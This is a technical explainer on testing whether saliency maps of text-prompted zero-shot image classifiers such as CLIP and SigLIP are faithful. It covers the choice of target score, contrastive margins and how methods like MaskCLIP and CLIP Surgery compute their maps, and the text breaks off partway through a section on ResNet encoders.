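# Testing whether saliency maps of text-prompted zero-shot image classifiers are faithful

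## Zero-shot classifiers, saliency maps and the meaning of faithfulness

A zero-shot image classifier assigns images to classes without any training on labelled examples of the task. The user writes a short description of each class, called a prompt, such as "a photo of a duck", and the model picks the prompt that best matches the image. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Google's SigLIP works in much the same way.

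A saliency map is a heat map that numerically rates how important each region of an image is to a chosen score of the model. Researchers and engineers use these maps to find out why a model gave an image a certain label, and especially whether it did so for a bad reason. For this, the map must be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness needs testing because a map can look sensible without being faithful.

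### From image and prompts to a label

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so they can be compared directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step used 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders to move the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The training data contained no outlines or boxes marking the objects. If ducks mostly appear on water, the water helps match a duck picture with its caption, and nothing in the procedure discourages the encoders from using it.

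Classification reuses this matching ability. The text encoder embeds one prompt per class, the image encoder embeds the image, and the model computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding $u$ and each prompt embedding $t_c$. To do so it divides both embeddings by their length (this is the normalisation) and takes their dot product. It then multiplies each similarity by a scale $\alpha$ and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

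$$s_c = \frac{u \cdot t_c}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert t_c \rVert}, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{\alpha s_c}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha s_j}}$$

The sum runs over all the classes on the user's list. Training sets the scale, and the inverse of the scale is called the temperature. Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100 to keep training stable, and *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses 100 in the formula.

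For example, in a case with two classes, an image might have a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a duck" and 0.26 to "a photo of a goose". Multiplying these by 100 gives 28 and 26. The softmax depends only on the difference, 2, so the probability of duck is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88.1%, and goose gets the remaining 11.9%. The classifier is therefore confident in duck even though the similarities differ by only 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

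For a photograph of a Bengal cat, *Leveraging Cross-Modal Neighbor Representation for Improved CLIP Classification* (2024) gives a scaled score of 33.09 for the Bengal prompt and 30.46 for the Abyssinian prompt. If those were the only two prompts, Bengal would get a probability of about 93%. For a photograph of an American pit bull terrier, the correct prompt scores 32.61 and "a photo of american bulldog" scores 32.80, so the wrong breed would get about 55% in the same kind of two-prompt comparison. Differences in the third decimal of the similarity can decide the label, and a saliency map may have to account for differences that small.

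The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, by 1.3 points over the bare class name. A bare name is often ambiguous (ImageNet contains both the crane that lifts loads and the crane that flies), and few captions in the training data were single words. Averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates for each class added another 3.5 points. After averaging, $t_c$ is no longer the embedding of a single sentence, so a map for "a photo of a duck" explains a slightly different classifier from the one in use.

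*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which replaces the softmax in training with a sigmoid function. The sigmoid scores each image-text pair on its own, using a learned scale and offset. A SigLIP probability for "duck" therefore does not change when the user adds "goose" to the list, and the probabilities need not add up to one. The ranking of the classes still follows the cosine similarity, because the scale and offset are the same for all of them. The later models are also more accurate. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports ImageNet accuracies of 68.3% for CLIP, 76.2% for SigLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2, with image encoders of the same type and size and images of 224 by 224 pixels.

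### Patches, attention and the class token

Most work on explaining CLIP concerns the versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts the image into equal squares called patches. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels yields $HW/P^2$ patches with sides of $P$ pixels, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position.

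The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the base size). In each layer, an operation called attention computes a set of weights over all the tokens for each token, then adds the weighted mixture of their contents to that token. One extra token, the class token, starts with no image content and accumulates it from layer to layer. In CLIP, the image embedding $u$ is a linear projection of the class token's final output.

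In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that CLIP's score does not use the final outputs of the patches. A patch affects the score only through what the class token takes up from it in the attention layers, either directly or by way of other patches. Attention also mixes content across the whole image, so the vector at a given position in a late layer no longer describes only the pixels at that position. A saliency map that draws on late-layer vectors can therefore highlight a patch of sky because that patch's token contains information about a bird elsewhere in the image.

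In SigLIP, a separate learned token pools the patch outputs after the last layer, through one additional attention layer, as *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes. This replaces the class token used in CLIP. SigLIP 2 pools the same way and divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches. Unlike in CLIP, the final patch outputs enter the score, so a mapping method built around CLIP's class token needs adapting for SigLIP.

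### One image, many maps

Every saliency map explains one number, its target score, which may be a similarity, a class probability, or a margin between two classes. A conventional classifier with 1,000 fixed classes has a fixed list of class scores, but a zero-shot classifier can score an image against any text, including text about something absent from the image. Each new text requires a new map of the same image.

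This follows from the scoring formula, in which the image embedding $u$ is the same for every prompt and the prompt only supplies the direction $t_c$ along which the model measures $u$. Some image content shifts $u$ strongly along the direction of "duck" and hardly at all along the direction of "lake". The parts of the image that matter to the score therefore differ between the two prompts, even though the image encoder's computation is identical.

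Zhao and colleagues give a clear example. They used their gradient-based method to compute maps of one photograph of a person in the snow. For the prompt "holding", the heat was concentrated around the person's hands, and for "standing" it moved to the legs. It also fell on some sticks in the background, which they suggest is probably because CLIP treats the sticks as standing in the snow. They may be right, but the heat on the sticks could equally be a fault of the map, and looking at the picture longer will not show which explanation is correct. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) make the general point in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* that heat on an irrelevant area can come from a poor mapping method or a flawed model, and it is hard to tell which.

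### What faithfulness is and what it is not

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning process behind a prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but work on images uses the same distinction. A saliency map is a grid of numbers and can't convey a reasoning process, so the working definition is narrower, and a map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the target score depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, states that the map should mark all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. For example, a map fails if it leaves out the water that drove a label or marks a wing that had no effect.

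Faithfulness should be defined as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where it goes wrong. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose judging how faithful a method is for particular models and tasks, or for particular kinds of input. The claim that a method "is faithful" is too broad to test if it specifies no model, prompt set or type of image.

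Plausibility is separate from faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. For example, Wang and colleagues note that an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture, can produce a believable saliency map without using the model. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasons. An explanation that looked odd would at least have made the judge hesitate.

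Object location is easier to confuse with faithfulness because it yields a number. If someone has outlined the duck, a program can compute how much of the heat falls inside the outline. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) calls this measure localisation and separates it from faithfulness. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) also separates the two, but calls the measure coherence. The latter paper justifies measuring overlap on the grounds that the model *should* concentrate mainly on the object. That is a standard for good models, so a map that accurately describes a bad model will rightly score poorly on it.

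A saliency map can be faithful whether or not the model's label is right. People often need a map most when the model has made a mistake, and a faithful map shows what the wrong label was based on. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided correct answers in any test of faithfulness, because those answers reflect what people think the model should do.

### The water ouzel

One photograph shows that these properties are all distinct. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined how CLIP labels an image of a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams. The method groups patches with similar content into clusters, blocks the model's attention to one cluster at a time, and measures how much the similarity to the prompt falls. CLIP gave the correct label, but the map highlighted the water around the bird. In another photograph, CLIP labelled a jaguar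 "cheetah", and the map highlighted the animal.

Suppose that these measurements are right. The table adds a hypothetical second map of the water ouzel, one that covers the bird neatly.

| Image and label | Label correct? | Score depends on | Map marks | Looks right to people? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water ouzel, "water ouzel" | Yes | Water | Water | No | Yes |
| Water ouzel, "water ouzel" | Yes | Water | Bird | Yes | No |
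| Jaguar, "cheetah" | No | Animal | Animal | Yes | Yes |

Most viewers would prefer the map in the second row because it matches the label and the outline of the bird. It would reassure users that the classifier recognises water ouzels, even though the classifier might well miss one on a lawn. The map in the first row looks broken, but it is the one that would alert users to this risk.

The water map comes from interfering with the model and measuring the result, which is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a map's appearance. But it may still not be the faithful one, because it depends on choices such as how many clusters to form, and blocking attention to a whole cluster puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Agarwal and colleagues also used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in new surroundings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on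 average, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Backgrounds therefore affect CLIP's accuracy, but very unevenly across classes. The average cannot establish whether CLIP relied on the background in a particular picture of a bird.

### Why every test is indirect

CLIP's weights are public, and a computer can record every multiplication that leads from the pixels to the score. It is still hard to determine how important each image region is, because the record contains no measure of importance. Someone has to define one, and reasonable definitions give different results.

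Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "a photo of a duck". Hiding either the bill or the water lowers the similarity to 0.27, but hiding both lowers it to 0.20, because either one can largely substitute for the other. Hiding the bill therefore lowers the similarity by 0.01 if it is hidden first and by 0.07 if it is hidden after the water. The average over the two orders, 0.04, is the bill's Shapley value in game theory. All three numbers describe the model correctly, but a saliency map can show only one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg list the independent contribution of each part of an input among the assumptions behind heat maps, though they are careful not to endorse it. Measuring every combination is also infeasible, since 196 patches can be hidden in about 10⁵⁹ combinations. "Hiding" a region is itself ambiguous, because something has to replace it.

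People cannot supply the correct answers to check a saliency map against because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, if they understood the model well enough to mark the regions it relies on, they would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test for measurable consequences that a faithful map ought to have. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* recounts how several of these tests came about. One group of researchers found that some maps barely changed when they altered the model's parameters. Another removed the pixels ranked as important, retrained the model, and found that several methods did about as well as random rankings. Later work showed that filling the gaps with a fixed value could distort such results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness,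 and it still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

A map that fails a well-made test has a definite fault, but passing shows only that it survived one attempt to refute it, and the value of that result depends on the test's assumptions. The work therefore has a natural order. The tester first settles the target score, then checks how the method computes its map and whether that computation follows the model's decision at all. Deletion and insertion tests come next. They remove regions from most to least salient, or add them to an empty image in that order, and record the score. The results depend on what fills the gaps, so the tester also needs to examine the choice of replacement. The scores mean little until they are compared with those of random maps and of models with random weights. The tester then changes the prompt, which can expose a convincing map as an artefact of wording,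 and after that edits images and disables model components to test specific claims, such as the one about the water. Object outlines and user studies come last because they measure location and people's responses, which are only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

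## Choosing the score that the map must explain

A saliency map explains one target score, but more than one score could fit the question "why did the model label this image duck?" Two maps of the same photograph for the same class can therefore disagree and both be faithful, each to its own target score. If someone tests a map against a score other than its target, a poor result may reflect only that mismatch.

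### Four candidate scores

| Target score | Formula | Question the map answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one prompt | $s_c$ | What makes the image match "a photo of a duck"? |
| Softmax probability | $p_c = e^{\alpha s_c} / \sum_j e^{\alpha s_j}$ | What makes the model choose duck from this list of classes? |
| Margin over a named rival | $m_{c,d} = s_c - s_d$ | What makes it choose duck rather than goose? |
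| Similarity averaged over $M$ templates | $\bar{s}_c = \dfrac{u \cdot \bar{t}_c}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert \bar{t}_c \rVert}$, with $\bar{t}_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} t_{c,m}$ | What makes the image match duck across many phrasings? |

The first and last rows are what *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) calls "Why P?" explanations. The middle two are contrastive because they explain one class by comparison with others.

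Replacing $s_c$ with $\bar{s}_c$ in the other targets combines them with template averaging. If each $t_{c,m}$ has length one, $\bar{s}_c$ is the mean of the $M$ separate similarities divided by the length of $\bar{t}_c$. A gradient-based map of $\bar{s}_c$ is then the mean of the single-template maps, up to a constant factor, as long as the method has not yet discarded negative values. That factor differs between classes, so for a probability or a margin, computing the map from the averaged embeddings is safer than averaging finished maps.

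### Where similarity and decision part ways

Take the earlier duck-or-goose photograph, and suppose that hiding regions has the following effects.

| Image | Duck | Goose | Margin | Probability of duck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 88.1% |
| Water hidden | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 88.1% |
| Bill hidden | 0.27 | 0.265 | 0.005 | 62.2% |

Hiding the water lowers the image's similarity to the duck prompt by 0.03, three times as much as hiding the bill, so a similarity map ranks the water first. But geese also swim, and the water supports both prompts equally. Hiding it leaves the margin and the probability unchanged, and the decision between the two classes depends on the bill.

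The similarity map is still a correct explanation of the similarity score. If someone searches a photo collection for "duck" and the software sorts the images by similarity, the water moves this picture up the results. The map is misleading only when a reader takes it to explain why the classifier chose duck over goose.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) describes the general form of the problem. Adding the same amount $t$ to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^t$, which cancels. But if $t$ depends on the image, adding it changes the gradients of the class scores. Lerma and Lucas demonstrated this on VGG19, a conventional image classifier, by adding to every class score ten times the summed activations at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They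 then made maps with Grad-CAM, a common method that weights a layer's feature maps by how strongly the target score responds to them. The probabilities and their maps did not change, but maps of the class score now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball or a maze.

They had to tamper with VGG19 to get this effect, but an unmodified zero-shot classifier can show it too, because its prompts describe things that share surroundings, body parts and colours. For the Bengal cat in the previous section, the label depended on a difference of 2.63 between two scaled scores, both above 30. A map of the Bengal score alone does not separate what produced that difference from what raised both scores.

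### Probability as a blend of margins

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows how maps of the probability relate to maps of the class scores. Let $M_k$ be the Grad-CAM map of the scaled score $\alpha s_k$, before the method discards negative values. The map of the probability of class $c$ is then

$$M(p_c) = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(M_c - M_k)$$

Each term compares class $c$ with one other class, and more probable classes get more weight. Content that supports all the classes equally cancels out. One of Cai's examples is a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The map of the tiger cat's class score also highlighted the boxer, but the map of the tiger cat's probability did not.

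With only duck and goose on the list, the formula reduces to $p(1-p)$ times the margin map. This factor is 0.105 at a probability of 88.1%, and it approaches zero as the model becomes more confident. When Cai's test network, ResNet-18, recognised an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, the probability map vanished. High confidence is common in CLIP because it multiplies similarities by a large scale. In a two-class comparison, a similarity gap of 0.1 gives a probability of 99.995%.

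Cai's remedy is to explain the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability. The map then survives, but what it explains shifts with the model's confidence. For a very confident prediction the second part vanishes and the map reverts to a plain map of the class score, with the water back in it. An average over a dataset would mix two kinds of explanation. The log-odds avoid this:

$$\ln \frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \alpha s_c - \ln \sum_{k \neq c} e^{\alpha s_k}$$

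The gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of the probability without the factor $p_c(1-p_c)$, so it still reflects the comparison with rival classes but does not fade as confidence rises. For duck and goose, the log-odds are 2 for the intact image, 2 with the water hidden and 0.5 with the bill hidden. The log-odds are best computed directly from the similarities, because a computer may round the probability to 1.

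The same gradient appears under the name "weighted contrast" in a 2022 paper by Wang and Wang. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated that paper's experiments on conventional classifiers in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. In one experiment, they changed image pixels very slightly in the directions given by different gradient maps, across nine networks. Following the gradient of the class score mainly raised that score, whereas following either the weighted contrast or the gradient of the margin over the strongest rival raised the probability and the accuracy.

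In another experiment, they used a network trained on 200 bird species and chose images where the runner-up had a probability above 10%. They kept only the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as favouring one of the top two classes, blurred the rest, and measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability. The runner-up's share started at 28.8%. It rose to 46.1% when they kept the regions from its class-score map, and to 75.9% when they kept those from its probability map. This comparison favours the probability map because it measures the quantity that map explains. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that the choice of target can matter a great deal for closely related classes.

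Published advice on whether to explain class scores or probabilities conflicts. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), but suggest class scores for methods like Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found nearly the reverse. Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path did better with class scores. Both papers choose the target that gives each method its best performance. To support a claim of faithfulness, the tester should first decide what needs explaining, and then look for a method that explains it well.

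### Finer-CAM

In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) build a contrast with similar classes into the map. They argue that Grad-CAM often highlights the whole bird because it explains one class at a time. For example, the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue, so a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak gives nearly the same map for either name, even though the wings distinguish the two species.

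Grad-CAM gives each feature map $A_k$ a weight equal to the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the map's $Z$ positions. Finer-CAM replaces the class score with a difference:

$$w_k^{c,d} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial\,(y^c - \gamma\, y^d)}{\partial A_k^{ij}} = w_k^c - \gamma\, w_k^d$$

Here $d$ is a similar class and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. The method sums the weighted feature maps and discards negative values. By default it uses $\gamma = 0.6$ and averages over the three most similar classes. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and setting it to 1 gives the full margin.

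The default is therefore a compromise between similarity and margin. In the duck example with $\gamma = 0.6$, hiding the water lowers $s_{duck} - 0.6\,s_{goose}$ by 0.012 and hiding the bill lowers it by 0.013, so the bill ranks only just above the water. Below a $\gamma$ of about 0.57, the water would rank first again.

For the main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, with labelled examples. They masked the most salient 5% of pixels and measured the relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in that of the most similar class. Adding the comparison to Grad-CAM gave these results:

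| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Deletion score, Grad-CAM | Deletion score, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | 0.079 | 0.076 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The relative drop rose by roughly a tenth in each case, while the ordinary deletion score, where lower is better, barely changed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the deletion score ignores rival classes and that comparing whole deletion curves makes little sense when a map marks only small details. Their argument is reasonable, but Finer-CAM is built to maximise something close to the relative drop. They acknowledge this for the version that compares the target with the second-ranked class alone, which gave a relative drop of 0.198 on Birds-525. Comparing the target with the fourth-ranked class gave 0.174, no better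 than plain Grad-CAM, so the benefit depends on which rival class is used.

Extending the method to zero-shot models is simple in principle. Text embeddings replace the trained classifier's weights, and the user names two prompts. In the paper's example, Grad-CAM responded only weakly to "red epaulets" on a blackbird, while comparing "red epaulets" with "bird" located the red shoulder patches. Zhang and colleagues present this extension through example images and do not measure its faithfulness. The comparison also removes the rest of the bird to find a part, which helps locate that part but does not explain a classification, because "bird" is not a rival label to "red epaulets".

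The default $\gamma$ may also not suit zero-shot classifiers. Zhang and colleagues chose it using trained classifiers, where most pairs of classes have weights with low similarity. Scores for two zero-shot prompts can be within a few percent of each other, as with the two cats, so subtracting 60% of the rival's score may leave much of the content the prompts share. For a claim about the decision between two prompts, $\gamma = 1$ is the better choice.

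Most other recent explanation methods for vision-language models explain the match between an image and one text at a time. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) scores pairs of image regions and words by their joint effect on the similarity. This explains a match in more detail but does not contrast two classes. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) multiplies the image's concept scores by those of the predicted class and lists the ten strongest concepts. For a picture labelled "sea", the list included a hammock and a paddleboard, though neither was visible. Because the method uses no rival class, it does not separate concepts that favour "sea" over the alternatives from those merely associated with it.

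### True label or predicted label

The choice between explaining the true label and the predicted label matters only when CLIP misclassifies an image. A map for the true label then shows what supports a label the model did not predict, so explaining the error requires a map that includes the predicted label.

Cai uses the predicted label for this reason, and adds that the true label is often unknown in practice. When ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the map for "hammerhead" highlighted the shark's tail, and Cai suggests that the error occurred because the tail resembles a hammerhead's. Cai also warns that using true labels makes a test of the map depend partly on the model's accuracy.

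Results from Zhao and colleagues show such an effect. They tested maps on ImageNet by deleting and inserting pixels and recording CLIP's accuracy, then subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, scored 0.137 with true labels and 0.113 with predicted labels. An older method, GAME, scored 0.025 with true labels and −0.007 with predicted labels. The prompts differ only for images that CLIP gets wrong, and accuracy counts only the true label as correct. On those images, a map for the true label can raise the score by revealing the evidence for that label first, while a faithful map for the wrong label reveals the evidence for the wrong label. A higher score with true labels therefore doesn't show that those maps explain CLIP's predictions better.

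This test has a second mismatch. Each map explains the similarity to a single prompt, but the accuracy depends on comparisons among 1,000 classes. A region like the water could rank high on a faithful similarity map and still have no effect on the accuracy.

When the true label is known, the most direct score to use for explaining an error is the margin of the predicted label over the true one. For the pit bull terrier that scored slightly higher as an American bulldog, most of the dog probably supports both prompts, and the margin of 0.19 between the scaled scores isolates what made the bulldog score higher. Examining each class separately can also help. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which describes the features behind a class score in words, examined a water snake that a model labelled "stick insect". The description for "stick insect"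 included slender antennae, apparently because of twig-like fragments in the background. The description for "water snake" included slithering through vegetation, which suggests that the model had also detected evidence for the correct label.

### The class list changes the explanation

The similarity between an image and a prompt does not depend on the other prompts on the list, but the probability does, and so does the margin if the rival is defined as the strongest competitor. Suppose the user adds "mallard" to a list of "duck" and "goose", and its similarity to the image is 0.285. With the same image and network, the predicted label changes from duck to mallard, the probability of duck falls from 88.1% to 35.9%, and duck's margin over its strongest rival falls from 0.02 to −0.005.

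The list also determines which regions matter. Suppose the only alternative to duck is "tractor", and its similarity stays at 0.18 whether the water or the bill is hidden. Hiding the water now reduces the margin from 0.10 to 0.07, while hiding the bill reduces it only to 0.09. The water, which ranked last when the alternative was goose, now ranks first. Both rankings are right, because water does help to tell a duck from a tractor.

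In the tractor case, the probability is also a poor score for a deletion test. It starts at 99.995% and is still 99.91% with the water hidden. The test could remove the most important region and record almost no change in probability, while the log-odds would fall from 10 to 7. For these reasons, results from a list of two easily separated classes are not directly comparable with results from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

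### What changes with SigLIP

The sigmoid that Zhai and colleagues use to train SigLIP gives each class this probability, where $b$ is the learned offset:

$$q_c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s_c + b)}}$$

This probability does not depend on any rival class. It always rises and falls with the similarity, so regions removed one at a time rank in the same order under either score. Like a similarity map, a map of $q_c$ therefore cannot show whether a region favours the class over its rivals. With an illustrative scale of 100 and offset of −28, the duck's sigmoid probability is 50% for the intact image, 4.7% with the water hidden and 26.9% with the bill hidden. The water seems decisive, although duck beats goose by the same margin with or without it.

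Users convert SigLIP's scores to probabilities in different ways. Hugging Face's *SigLIP* page, which documents a widely used software version, applies the sigmoid to each label. *BiCLIP* (2026), which adapts such models to new domains, describes a softmax over the candidate classes as the typical choice for zero-shot classification. With a softmax, the offset cancels, and the probability of duck against goose is again 88.1%, 88.1% and 62.2% in the three cases. A claim to explain "SigLIP's class probability" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the conversion. The margin avoids this ambiguity because it is computed from the similarities before either conversion.

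### What to fix before testing

The tester should settle the following points before looking at any maps. Otherwise, it is easy to pick the target that gives the most attractive map or the best faithfulness score.

- **Model and prompts.** Record the exact model version, every prompt word for word, and how the templates are averaged. For SigLIP, even the padding of the text matters: Hugging Face instructs users to pad prompts to the maximum length, as in training.
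- **Class list.** Publish all of it, including classes that never win.
- **Target score.** Give the formula, including the scale, any offset, the choice of softmax or sigmoid, and the value of $\gamma$ if the method uses one.
- **Label.** State whether the map explains the predicted or the true label, and report correctly and wrongly classified images separately.
- **Rival.** Choose it on the intact image and keep it for the whole test. If the program picks the strongest rival again after each deletion, the target changes partway through.
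- **Test score.** Use the same score for the map and the test. If they have to differ, say so and explain why the comparison is still informative.

For the duck photograph, a sufficient description of the target would be "the image's cosine similarity to 'a photo of a duck' minus its cosine similarity to 'a photo of a goose', with no template averaging and with goose as the rival throughout".

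## How the maps are computed and whether they follow the model's decision

After choosing the target score, the tester can examine how a method computes a heat map from the model's internal values. Some methods use values that aren't used to compute the score, some work on an altered copy of the model, and some give the same map for every prompt. The tester can find these faults by reading the formulas, before running a deletion test.

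### The last layer of CLIP's vision transformer

Many mapping methods for CLIP draw on the last attention layer. For each token $i$, this layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each a vector with $C$ channels. It compares the class token's query with all the keys to get the attention weights $a_i$, and the class token then collects the values in those proportions:

$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{cls} \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{C}}\right)$$

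The layer adds $o$ to the class token's vector. The result passes through a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately, and then through a final projection that outputs the image embedding $u$.

Each patch also has its own query and uses it to collect values. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) describes the outputs of the class token and the patches as differently weighted mixtures of the same values. CLIP uses only the class token's mixture. In *gScoreCAM*, Chen, Li and colleagues found that the gradients in the last layer were zero everywhere except at the class token. Replacing all 196 final patch outputs with random numbers would leave the similarity to "a photo of a duck" unchanged, but it would completely change a map based on those outputs.

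This applies only to the last layer's patch *outputs*. The patches' *values* do contribute to the score, each in proportion to its attention weight.

### Comparing patches with the prompt

The simplest map takes the cosine similarity between each final patch output and the prompt embedding, then stretches the grid of values over the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found that this map usually highlights the background more than the object. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the map averaged about 20 points lower on the object than elsewhere, on a scale from −100 to 100. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) had already reported the effect and proposed "reversed CLIP" as a simple remedy.

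In the transformer versions of CLIP, the map uses outputs that play no part in the score, so heat on the background is not evidence that the label depends on the background. Li and colleagues treat this heat as a fault because it contradicts human perception, but moving it onto the object does not make the map better evidence of what the label depends on.

**MaskCLIP** uses the values instead. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, drop the queries and keys of the last attention layer and send each patch's value straight through the remaining projections, which can be written as one function $F$:

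$$M_i = \cos\big(F(v_i),\, t_c\big)$$

*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) still uses this design as a reference configuration and describes it as widely adopted. The design is closer to the score than the raw map, but it leaves out the attention weights. Suppose a water patch matches "duck" at 0.30 and has an attention weight of 0.01, while a bill patch matches at 0.20 and has a weight of 0.10. If their value vectors are equally long, the bill contributes 0.020 and the water 0.003, in arbitrary units, but MaskCLIP ranks the water first because it leaves out the weights.

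**CLIP Surgery**, from Li and colleagues, changes more of the model. It replaces the comparison of queries with keys by a comparison of values with values, so that each patch mostly collects content from patches like itself:

$$\text{softmax}(\kappa\, QK^{\top})\,V \;\;\rightarrow\;\; \text{softmax}(\kappa\, VV^{\top})\,V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. Altering the attention in several layers at once destabilised the model, so Li and colleagues run a second path beside the original one. From the seventh layer onwards, the second path adds up the outputs of the altered attention and skips the feed-forward blocks. The map comes from the second path and the label from the original one.

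They left out the feed-forward blocks because their outputs were far from the embeddings of correct prompts, and because maps without them highlighted the object more. But those blocks helped to produce the label, so a faithful map should reflect their effect, even if they lower the score for the right class.

The last step subtracts whatever the prompts have in common. For one patch, the published formulas simplify to

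$$M_i(c) = s_{i,c} - \sum_k \pi_k\, s_{i,k}$$

where $s_{i,k}$ is the patch's similarity to prompt $k$, and the weights $\pi_k$ come from a softmax over the image's similarities with a scale of only 2. For the duck photograph with similarities of 0.28 and 0.26, the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so the duck map is about half the patch-by-patch margin of duck over goose. This is a real comparison between classes, which most methods lack. It also means that the map changes with the class list, so a published CLIP Surgery map is incomplete without that list. When there is only one prompt, Li and colleagues subtract the features of an empty text instead.

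### The case for patch-text maps

In defence of these maps, there is evidence that they locate concepts well. Zhou and colleagues built MaskCLIP to outline objects without training. On the PASCAL Context dataset, it raised the average overlap between predicted and labelled areas from 9.0% with the raw patch outputs to 21.7%. Li and colleagues report an increase from 17.4% to 55.8% on PASCAL VOC 2012 with CLIP Surgery, using an easier measure limited to classes present in the image. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven methods on two sets of paintings. CLIP Surgery found the most objects in both, although LeGrad, the runner-up, ran on a different CLIP encoder.

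These results show that the patches contain information about the objects at their positions, so someone who wants to find the duck in a photograph can use such a map with some confidence. But the class token may not have used that information. In the water ouzel photograph, the bird's patches might match "water ouzel" very well, and a patch-text map would then cover the bird neatly, even if the label depended on the water. Zhao and colleagues also object that the features these methods highlight are not necessarily used in the final prediction.

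### ResNet encoders and SigLIP

CLIP also comes in versions whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. These versions have no class token. An attention layer pools the final feature map, using the average over all positions as its query. Zhou and colleagues write the result as

$$u = \sum_i a_i\, F(v_i)$$

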